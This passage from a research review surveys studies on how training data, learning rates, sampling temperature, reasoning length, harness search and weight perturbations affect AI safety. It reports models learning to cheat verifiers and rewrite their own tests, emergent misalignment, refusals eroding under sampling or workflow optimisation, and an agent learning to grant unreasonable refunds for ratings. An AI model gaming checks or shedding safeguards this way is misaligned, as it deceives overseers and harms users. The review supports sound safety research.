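Sharing weights between prompts can suppress cheating or amplify it, depending on *u*. Training reinforces an answer when its reward exceeds the model's average reward on that problem. Call that average *V*, which is also the share of the model's answers that pass. Now take the wrong answer "97":

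1. On a problem that accepts "97", the answer earns 1, which is 1 − *V* above average. Training pushes it up.
2. On a problem that rejects "97", it earns 0, which is *V* below average. Training pushes it down.
3. Because the problems share weights, a push on one problem affects the others, and the pushes add up. The total is proportional to *u*(1 − *V*) − (1 − *u*)*V*, which simplifies to *u* − *V*.

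If half of the model's answers pass, training makes a wrong answer less likely if it passes on only 4 of 64 problems, since 4/64 is less than 0.5, and more likely if it passes on 48. The pass rate rises during training, so the same wrong answer may become more likely at first and less likely later.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to answer "97" on every problem and that updates carry over equally between problems. Li and colleagues derive a more general version that replaces *u* with a weighted share, which is how much of the model's probability for the wrong answer falls on problems where that answer is accepted. Even this version covers only part of the effect, and they do not use it to predict exactly where suppression turns into amplification.

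They measured cheating by the *hack fraction*, the chance that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It started at about 0.13. With GRPO, it fell by 0.103 when only one problem accepted the wrong answer and rose by 0.663 when all 64 did. The change in hack fraction crossed zero at *u* = 0.27. With plain gradient descent, a simpler training method, it crossed zero at *u* = 0.07, and at *u* = 1 the model cheated on every problem and got none right. Both crossing points are interpolated, because *m* was always a power of two.

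To check that sharing was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network. The hack fraction then rose by only 0.002 for each doubling of *u*, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.021 for the shared network.

The starting model affects the shape of the boundary. In the main experiment, earlier training had concentrated each wrong answer on the problems that accepted it, and cheating rose gradually with *u*. In another experiment, the starting model was about equally likely to give the wrong answer on all problems. Training then suppressed that answer even when only half of the problems rejected it, and amplified it only at *u* = 1, so cheating rose abruptly rather than gradually. A boundary found for one starting model may therefore be in the wrong place for another.

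A stronger KL penalty did not always make the model safer. At *u* = 1/64, ordinary training nearly eliminated the wrong answer, but raising β to 0.3 pulled the model back to its starting mixture of right and wrong answers and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the starting mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

### Equal verifier scores, different amounts of cheating

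Li and colleagues also varied the learning rate together with *u*. The table shows how much the hack fraction changed from its starting value at the lowest and highest values of *u*, and the final verifier reward at *u* = 1. Adam is a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each weight.

| Method | Learning rate | Change at *u* = 1/64 | Change at *u* = 1 | Verifier reward at *u* = 1 |
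|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| GRPO | 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 | 0.996 |
| GRPO | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 | 0.998 |
| GRPO | 0.003 | −0.077 | +0.869 | 1.000 |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 | 0.987 |
| Plain gradient descent | 1 | +0.153 | +0.771 | 0.906 |

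The table leaves out the largest learning rates for Adam and plain gradient descent, at which training broke down.

The three higher Adam learning rates are the clearest example of configurations that a tuner could not tell apart by reward. At *u* = 1, all three earned a verifier reward of 1.000, but their final hack fractions were about 0.16, about 0.73 and nearly 1. Li and colleagues break ties by taking the smallest learning rate, which also happens to be the safest of the three. A developer who preferred the fastest training would have picked a model that cheats on almost every problem.

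The unsafe region here covers high values of *u* at moderate learning rates, and under Adam at a learning rate of 0.01 it extends down to *u* = 1/64. Its edge is steep, since tripling the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 raised the hack fraction by more than half. Without measurements between those two rates, it is unclear whether the fraction jumps or rises continuously. The crossing point of 0.27 for GRPO also depends on the learning rate, because at 0.0003 the average hack fraction fell even at *u* = 1.

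The verifier's score also failed to show which of its mistakes mattered. Li and colleagues started from a model with both kinds of wrong answer and repaired the verifier in two ways. One repair removed a single wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem, and the other removed 64 wrong answers that it accepted on one problem each. Both repairs eliminated the same number of mistakes and kept the verifier's reward at 0.973 or above. But the first repair produced a more accurate model, by 8 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003.

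This is strong evidence, but only about a very small system. The experimenters planted the wrong answers in the starting model, and those answers were arithmetic errors rather than harmful acts. Nobody has yet measured *u* for a large language model and its verifier.

### What the training data contributes

The data a model is trained on before reinforcement learning can determine whether it later cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file tests it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. Training rewards the model for passing the test, while the experimenters separately record whether the arithmetic is correct.

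Only two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The experimenters then tried fine-tuning the others first, on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the approximately 1.2% that passed by cheating. By the end of reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, still hardly cheated.

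Khalifa and colleagues next made cheating examples 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000. For Llama 3.2 3B, all three shares led to a cheating rate of about 80%, and the share affected only how soon cheating began. For two small Qwen models, the 5% share led to final rates of about 19% and 40%, while the larger shares led to rates between 45% and 52%. In this sweep of one setting at three levels, cheating emerged across an extended region whose edge differed between models.

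The same Llama model had cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the larger set, which contained about 187 cheating examples. The 5% set contained only 100, so the number of cheating examples alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets also differ in size.

Harmless data can also affect safety. Of the 150 models that Fraser and colleagues tested, 100 come from training each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds per pairing and a copy saved after each of five epochs (passes through the data). The other 50 come from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

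The model fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after fine-tuning in all four pairings of model and dataset, and with every seed. Training for more epochs did not bring the rate back down. Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect of extra epochs. One reported a small fall in the rate between the first and fifth epochs, and another reported a general rise.

Llama lost far less safety when trained on its own answers. After one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it was slightly safer than before training, but by the end it was slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the data causes most of the damage, not fine-tuning itself.

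The unsafe region therefore extends across at least five epochs for ordinary instruction data. If a developer's limit is close to the base model's rate, the boundary lies within the first epoch, where there are no measurements. Fraser and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.00002 and the batch size at 64. They also report no task scores, so we can't tell from their results whether the safer and less safe models would have looked equally good to a tuner.

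### When the training score predicts the harm

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from training a model to misbehave in one narrow area. Researchers reported it in 2025, after models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow behaviour without the broad misbehaviour, but found none.

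They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some lowered it and restarted, and others cycled it up and down in three different patterns. They also varied the warm-up period at the start of the smooth schedules. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means safer.

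To find out whether any schedule was an exception to the usual pattern, they searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss (the model's prediction error on its training data) and a better safety score than the other. The largest such safety advantage was 16 or 17 points with only 24 test questions, but it shrank to between about 1.5 and 4 points with 200 or more, so most of it was noise. They varied one part of the training recipe in several ways and found neither a hidden safe region nor a sharp boundary.

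Training loss predicted misalignment much better than the schedule did. Runs with lower loss were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 on two safety scores for 320 questions about harmful topics. Zhang and colleagues' claim that loss dominates holds for those questions, but on 200 general questions the correlation was 0.51, so loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs.

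This result is evidence against the idea that small changes in training settings hide large differences in safety, because models with similar loss were similarly misaligned. But it would not reassure a developer who tunes for low loss, because that tuning would favour the most misaligned models. The training data was harmful advice, so models that fit it better also learned more harmful behaviour. With harmless data, loss and safety might not be so closely linked. The result also does not contradict AsFT, which found that changing the learning rate could switch off certain defences, because Zhang and colleagues tested no defences.

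In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that safety was robust, contrary to expectation, in models that act through simulated software tools. In one test, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. The agent guessed a dose and changed the record before safety training, but asked for the dose afterward.

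Plaut trained the models with direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour the better one. Some models trained on safety first and then on helpfulness. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived the second stage:

persistence = (*S*₂ − *S*ₕ) / (*S*₁ − *S*ₕ).

Here *S*₁ is the safety score after safety training alone, *S*₂ is the score after both stages, and *S*ₕ is the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, if these were 2.5, 2.34 and 1.5 on the study's scale of 0 to 3, persistence would be 0.84. The actual average across the four models was also 0.84, at both strengths of the KL penalty that Plaut tried. For individual models it ranged from 0.64 to 1.05.

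The experiment covered all 480 combinations of four starting models, two KL strengths, two sizes of trainable add-on to the network, two evaluators, five training sequences and three seeds. Changing the KL strength or the add-on size made little difference. The result looks like a plateau with no boundary, but the experiment tested only two values of each of these settings and would have missed a boundary outside that range.

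Across all these configurations, larger gains in helpfulness tended to come with smaller gains in safety, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Choosing settings to maximize helpfulness would therefore tend to select less safe models, but the loss of safety would be roughly predictable from the helpfulness score.

Plaut's result is compatible with the damage Fraser and colleagues found. Fraser and colleagues measured whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, whereas Plaut measured whether an agent handles mostly legitimate requests carefully. Plaut also ran the safety training immediately before the helpfulness training, on tasks of the same kind. The study does not rule out the less encouraging possibility that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

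*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a gradual trade-off. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a penalty of strength λ for doing worse on alignment data. They prove that one part of the possible safety loss shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, while the limit on lost capability grows in proportion to λ. Experiments with five values of λ and several datasets produced smooth curves. However, the alignment data consisted of general instructions, and they measured prediction error on it rather than harmful behaviour, so refusals could still change abruptly while prediction error changed smoothly.

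### Few of these experiments vary two settings together

Varying one setting at a time can miss an unsafe region that appears only when two settings combine. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied two properties of harmless fine-tuning data in a three-by-three grid, with one seed per cell, and found large safety losses only where both properties were unfavourable. Changing one property at a time from the mildest corner would cover five of the nine cells and miss the four where both properties change.

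The best joint sweep here covers learning rate and *u*, in the smallest model. Li and colleagues also varied *u* together with the verifier's error rate, each over an eightfold range. Differences in *u* accounted for 43% of the variation in cheating, and the error rate for only 12%. An audit that counted the verifier's mistakes would have focused on the less important quantity. Plaut's design covers more settings but uses only two values for each numerical one, which is enough to detect an effect but not to trace a boundary.

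None of these studies varied the learning rate and the KL penalty together in a language model with billions of weights. Çağatan and Zhao likewise tried their fixes separately, but two changes that fail separately might work together. Their gridworlds would suit a joint sweep of learning rate and KL penalty, since the hidden reward is exact and the smallest model has only 1.5 billion weights. Testing every combination of five learning rates and five KL strengths with three seeds would take 75 training runs per puzzle, and each run would yield both an observed and a hidden score.

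## Do safety failures depend on deployment settings?

Safety failures also depend on settings that an operator can change after training. Studying these takes much less compute than studying training settings, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. Researchers have measured the effects of random sampling, of letting a model reason before it answers, and of the prompts, tools and code that surround a model when it works as an agent. Changing any of these can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Most experiments change one setting at a time, so they provide little evidence about combinations.

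### How sampling settings change what a model can write

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score *z*ᵢ for every token *i* in its vocabulary, and the temperature *T* determines how those scores become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding. At any positive temperature, every token is possible in principle.

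Top-k and top-p sampling remove the less likely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

The settings interact. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 92% of the time, a hedge 6% of the time and compliance 2% of the time, and that each opening is a single token. The formula then gives these probabilities at other temperatures:

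| Temperature | Refusal | Hedge | Compliance | Openings that top-p of 0.95 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.05% | Refusal |
| 1 | 92% | 6% | 2% | Refusal, hedge |
| 1.5 | 80.7% | 13.1% | 6.3% | All three |

The last column assumes that the software applies the temperature before top-p, as is common. Setting top-p to 0.9 excludes the compliant opening at all three temperatures, so a developer who kept that setting and varied only the temperature would never see it, however many answers they sampled.

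### Refusals flip more often at higher temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen measured how often sampling changes whether a model refuses. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each, with top-p and top-k off, producing 70,080 answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table shows the share of requests that flipped, meaning that the five answers at one temperature did not all receive the same label.

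| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled between temperatures 0 and 1, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above 0.3. A temperature range that is safe for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

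Higher temperatures did not make the models comply more often on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, and Larsen suggests that some of those answers were too incoherent to engage with the request. The unsafe region therefore depends on the safety measure. Temperature 1 looks like the safest of the four settings if the limit applies to average compliance, but the worst if it applies to the share of requests with inconsistent answers.

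Most safety benchmarks use a single answer per request, and Larsen also tested how far a developer can trust that answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer had the same label as the majority of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. With the temperature held fixed, one answer matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one sample for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

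Those numbers are high enough for a developer who wants to know what a model usually does, but too low for finding rare failures, because the majority label hides them. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority label is refusal, and a single refusal counts as correct. At that 15% compliance rate, three independent samples would all be refusals about 61% of the time (0.85³), and ten would all be refusals about 20% of the time.

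Some of the flips come from the measurement itself. Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 154 of the 876 requests, probably because of small rounding differences in the graphics processors. The judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those 154, so at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge.

The flips also cluster by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. An overall flip rate may therefore overstate the instability on more dangerous requests.

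### Temperature and reasoning in models that think before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before its final answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, introduced PreSafe, a training method that teaches such a model to decide, before it starts reasoning, whether to refuse. They varied the temperature, top-p and top-k for two models trained this way and measured the share of malicious requests that each failed to refuse.

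The failure rate generally rose as sampling became more random, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the failure rate climbed steeply once the temperature passed 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, although safety still declined at very high values. Chen and colleagues ran their main evaluation at a temperature of 0.6, below that steep rise, so their main results don't cover an operator who raises the temperature to 1 to get more varied answers.

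This seems to contradict Larsen's finding that compliance was lowest at temperature 1. The difference may come from the requests, which were plain in Larsen's experiment but are disguised in WildJailbreak. The measures also differ, since Chen and colleagues might count a muddled answer that neither helps nor refuses as a failure, while Larsen might not count it as compliance. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

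Switching off reasoning had a far larger effect. Chen and colleagues compared three models with and without reasoning, before any PreSafe training. They used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and StrongReject, a set of 313 requests that break usage policies.

| Model | Reasoning | AIME 2024 score | Failures, StrongReject | Failures, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | On | 50.0% | 70.9% | 79.6% |
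| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Off | 19.3% | 3.1% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | On | 40.0% | 32.3% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Off | 14.0% | 3.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | On | 56.7% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Off | 21.1% | 0.5% | 14.5% |

A tuner that maximized the mathematics score would turn reasoning on for all three models, which is the less safe setting for each. Training can avoid this conflict. After PreSafe training, the 7B model with reasoning on scored 46.0% on the competition and failed on only 3.4% of StrongReject requests.

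Safety failures also depended on how much reasoning the model was allowed, and the pattern differed by test. On StrongReject, failures fell steadily as Chen and colleagues shortened the reasoning from 1,024 tokens towards zero. On WildJailbreak, failures stayed high until the limit reached about 32 tokens, then dropped sharply. A developer who used only StrongReject would expect a moderate limit on reasoning to improve safety moderately, but it would help very little with WildJailbreak's disguised requests.

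### Searching one configuration in depth

When a model acts as an agent, calling tools and reacting to the results, one unlikely token can lead to an action that nobody can undo. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should search for such outcomes instead of relying on a few samples to reveal them. Its tool, BOA, takes as input a model, its sampling settings, a prompt, an environment of tools, a judge that labels behaviour as safe or unsafe, and a likelihood budget ε. Lin and colleagues call these inputs together a deployment configuration. The term is broader here than elsewhere in this report because it includes the prompt and the judge.

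A *trajectory* is one complete run, made up of the model's outputs and the environment's responses. BOA considers only trajectories that are reasonably likely, but a fixed probability threshold would not work, because every long run is improbable. Two hundred tokens that each had a 90% chance have a joint probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The threshold therefore depends on the length *n*:

τ(*n*) = ε · *L*ₙ,

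where *L*ₙ is the average probability of the first *n* tokens in runs that last at least that long. The safety score *S* is then the total probability of the safe trajectories above the threshold, divided by the total probability of all trajectories above it. Suppose the safe trajectories above the threshold have a combined probability of 0.7, the unsafe ones 0.1, and everything below the threshold 0.2. The score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. A score of 1 means only that the likely trajectories are safe, since unsafe ones below the threshold do not count.

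BOA estimates the score as follows:

1. Extend the model's output four tokens at a time, keeping up to ten alternative continuations at each step.
2. Have the judge rate the partial outputs. Explore widely at first, then give priority to the branches that look least safe.
3. When a branch contains a valid tool call, run it in the environment and start a new tree from the result. Count malformed calls as safe, because they never execute.
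4. If the search stops before a branch finishes, complete that branch several times at random and average the judge's ratings.
5. Pass the ratings back up the tree, weighting each branch by its probability.

Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, with up to ten minutes of search per prompt. (Their stated quota of six prompts in each of eight risk categories would give 48.) They compared BOA with the benchmark's usual method, one greedy run per prompt, and BOA found unsafe trajectories on prompts where the greedy run was safe. Even on prompts where all four models' greedy runs were safe, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 on average. Over all 72 prompts, the two safest models averaged only 0.53 and 0.52. Those averages do not estimate everyday safety, because they deliberately included many prompts on which the greedy runs were unsafe or differed between models.

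The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from searching. BOA explored each model at its default settings, with temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7, whereas the greedy run used temperature 0. For most of the models, the search generated about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs, so 10 to 20 random samples at the default temperature would have been a fairer baseline. Lin and colleagues define the score by probability, but their experimental section describes it as the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. A plain fraction would make a model look less safe than it is, because the search favours unsafe branches.

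BOA's main limitation for mapping is that it examines one configuration deeply instead of covering many. Lin and colleagues used one set of sampling settings per model, so their results cannot show where a safe temperature becomes unsafe. The search took an average of 139 seconds per prompt on Qwen2.5 32B, so testing every combination of five temperatures and five top-p values on 72 prompts would take about 70 hours. A developer could instead sample lightly over the whole grid, as Larsen did for temperature, and save BOA for configurations near the limit.

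### Tuning the harness

An agent's behaviour also depends on its *harness*, the software through which a model receives information and acts. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into seven kinds of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, stored skills, memory, the tools themselves, settings for helper agents, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools). Developers used to revise these by hand. Automatic harness search works like autoresearch, except that the AI agent edits the harness instead of a training script, and the outer metric is the share of benchmark tasks solved.

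The space of possible harnesses is discrete and has no fixed number of dimensions, since an edit can add a new tool or rewrite the control code. Evaluating each harness also takes substantial resources. *HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 15 new candidates per benchmark. A search this small leaves almost the whole space untested, and many untested harnesses might match the winner's score but behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in models produced by underspecified training pipelines.

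Several studies from 2026 tested whether the improvements carry over to new tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, split 89 command-line tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average test score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. They found large gains in long games, but they adapted the harness to each game separately, so those gains are not evidence that one improved harness works elsewhere.

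Zhang and colleagues used 50 programming tasks for the search and set aside 450. The table shows the share of tasks solved with the starting harness, an earlier search method called AHE, and successive versions of their own method.

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, general edits only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
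| The same, plus the agent's own feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9 points on the tasks it searched with and only about 3 on the others. HarnessCompass transferred better, partly because it rejects edits that mention particular tasks or files. Adding feedback from the agent raised the search score by 4 points, but the held-out score fell by 2.6, so a tuner using only the search score would have accepted a worse harness. These differences are small, though, since 4 points on 50 tasks is two tasks.

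In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of runs. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score the tuner had seen. They caution that the test tasks may simply have been harder. On three of their four benchmarks, every harness lost part of its gain when they paired it with a different model.

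Overfitting is common, but some searches produce gains that carry over to new tasks. Hong and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.89 percentage points on separate test tasks across six benchmarks, and *HarnessBank* (2026) reports statistically significant gains on tasks the search had not used. The evidence in *DarwinX* (2026) is weaker because its harness solved only one more of the 41 held-out tasks than the commercial agent Claude Code (68.3% versus 65.9%). *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a further precaution, drawing each batch of search tasks from five benchmarks.

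### What happens to safety during a harness search

Testing on held-out tasks shows whether performance carries over, but not whether the system is safe, unless someone also measures safety. Ursekar and colleagues write that their score is the task's own verifier "and nothing else". Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also report task scores but no safety measure, so the effect of their searches on safety is unknown. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists weakened safety among the unsolved problems of automatic harness improvement.

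An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), measured an agent's safety before and after optimizing its workflow, meaning the way it divides a task into separate calls to the model. The study used an existing tool, AFlow, to search for better workflows over 20 rounds, scoring candidate workflows on ordinary programming problems. The agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate at which it produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

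The winning workflow looked harmless: the model wrote three independent solutions and then picked the best one. Shao and colleagues found that it tended to pick more detailed solutions, which were sometimes the more harmful ones. Repeated attempts could also lower the refusal rate by themselves. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, and the agent refused only when all three attempts did, the overall rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%. That is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence. Shao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, at which three attempts at the same request should often agree, so the selection step or other changes to the workflow probably contributed. Instructing the model to consider safety when choosing among the solutions raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

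They found a similar decline in an agent that learned through its memory. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on programming tasks and saved summaries of the strategies it used. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Telling the agent to treat the memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to 66.9%.

The change can also be abrupt. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent's safety stayed stable for 50 rounds and then collapsed by round 60, so a safety test in round 50 would have given no warning. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings.

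These experiments show that a search for better performance can produce a less safe agent, but they do not map the space. The workflow experiment compares one starting point with one final result for a single model, so it can't show whether another workflow would have solved as many problems while still refusing harmful requests. More recent work measures safety in systems designed to improve it directly. *SafeEvolve* (2026) reports that continually updating an agent's skills made it substantially less safe on malicious requests than leaving the harness fixed, and *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) makes safety part of the search.

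Researchers could extend the evidence without running new searches. HarnessFlow archives the code and task score of the harnesses it tries, including those it rejects, with up to 90 new ones across its six benchmarks. Running a safety test on each of them would let researchers compare its safety with its task score.

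## What do maps of a model's weight space show?

Several groups have mapped the area around a finished model by changing its weights directly, without any training, and measuring the safety of the result. In most random directions, the model stays safe over a wide range of changes, and then its safety drops sharply. The safe range can be much smaller in the directions that fine-tuning follows.

### How to draw a slice

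Nobody can map billions of dimensions in full, so researchers draw a *slice*, which is a line or a plane through the trained weights. They draw a line as follows:

1. Start from the trained weights, θ.
2. Choose a direction *d*, which is a list with one number for each weight. The numbers may be random, or they may point towards another model, such as a fine-tuned version of the same one.
3. If the direction is random, rescale it so that its length in each layer of the network equals the length of the weights in that layer. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.)
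4. Add α times the direction to the weights, give the altered model a set of harmful requests, and record the share that it answers.
5. Repeat for a range of values of α.

The result is the curve *f*(α) = *s*(θ + α*d*). After the rescaling, α = 0.1 means that every layer moves by 10% of its length, so slices of different models can be compared. A plane uses two directions and two multipliers.

### The safety basin

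Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew such slices for four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They tested the models on 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and counted an answer as unsafe if it contained no standard refusal phrase. A two-dimensional slice with 20 steps along each axis requires about 400 altered models and 32,000 answers.

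Close to the trained weights, the altered models were about as safe as the original. Beyond a certain distance, the rate of unsafe answers rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance a *safety basin*, and they found one in all four models. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion version.

The distance to the edge of the basin depends on the direction. Along one random line, LLaMA2 wrote fluent advice on creating computer viruses at α = −0.25 but refused at α = +0.25. At −0.5 and +0.5 it produced only fragments, which the search for refusal phrases would count as unsafe, so the outermost part of the "unsafe" area contains models that are broken rather than dangerous. But LLaMA2 stayed fluent out to about 0.4, well past the edge, and the basin also appeared when a separate safety model judged the answers.

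To summarise a slice in one number, Peng and colleagues introduced the VISAGE score:

VISAGE = average of [100 − *s*(α)], for α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5,

where *s* is the percentage of unsafe answers. They average the score over three random directions, and higher is safer. The formula includes only points where *s* is below 100. As written, it therefore measures the depth of the basin much more than its width. Suppose two models give 5% unsafe answers inside their basins and 100% outside. Both score 95, even if one basin ends at α = 0.1 and the other at α = 0.4.

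Models that look equally safe on an ordinary test can have quite different VISAGE scores. The four models gave unsafe answers to between 0.2% and 2.5% of the 520 AdvBench requests. Their VISAGE scores ranged from 90.4 for LLaMA3 down to Vicuna's score, which Peng and colleagues report as both 77.4 and 73.3.

Their evidence that the score predicts damage from fine-tuning is weak. They fine-tuned only LLaMA2 and Vicuna, and ten harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 85.2% for LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, and 89.2% for Vicuna. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless says the score correlates with resilience to fine-tuning attacks. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare defences on a fine-tuned Qwen model, again with random directions.

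The basin also changes with deployment settings, such as the system prompt. Removing the system prompt from an older version of Mistral cut its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights were the same. In Peng and colleagues' own table, LLaMA2's safety-minded system prompt lowered the newer Mistral's score from 82.0 to 73.7, which contradicts their claim that this prompt improves safety in every model.

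For some requests, the trained weights are less safe than nearby weights. Peng and colleagues tested six prompts that attackers had written specifically to get past LLaMA2's refusals, and four succeeded. Slightly altered copies of the model resisted these prompts much better. A model can therefore be in a basin for plain requests but less safe than its neighbors against attacks tailored to its exact weights.

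### The basin is narrow in some directions

*AsFT* reports that how far a model's weights can move before it becomes unsafe varies greatly with direction. The paper compares an *alignment direction* with a harmful direction. The alignment direction is found by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of the version with it, and the harmful direction is found by fine-tuning on harmful data. The table gives the largest movement at which each model stayed safe.

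| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

*AsFT* proposes a defence that adds a penalty to fine-tuning. The penalty is λ times the squared length of the part of the weight change that does not lie along the alignment direction. In tests where 0 to 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, an average of 21.5% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 4.1% when the penalty was added. Accuracy on the intended task was about the same. Values of λ from 0.1 to 10 worked well.

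The narrow basin may explain why, in the results described earlier, two other defences failed outside a small range of learning rates. A higher rate usually moves the weights further, so a model heading in a harmful direction reaches the basin's edge sooner. With the AsFT penalty, harmfulness stayed low over a wider range of rates. This fits the explanation, but the experiment did not measure where each run crossed the edge.

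### Random noise, fine-tuning and the worst case

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find and with several real fine-tuning directions, all scaled to the same length. When moved in random directions, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models kept nearly the same scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety until they reached an edge, where performance collapsed. Mistral's basin, the region inside this edge, was smaller for safety than for general knowledge. In the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance tested.

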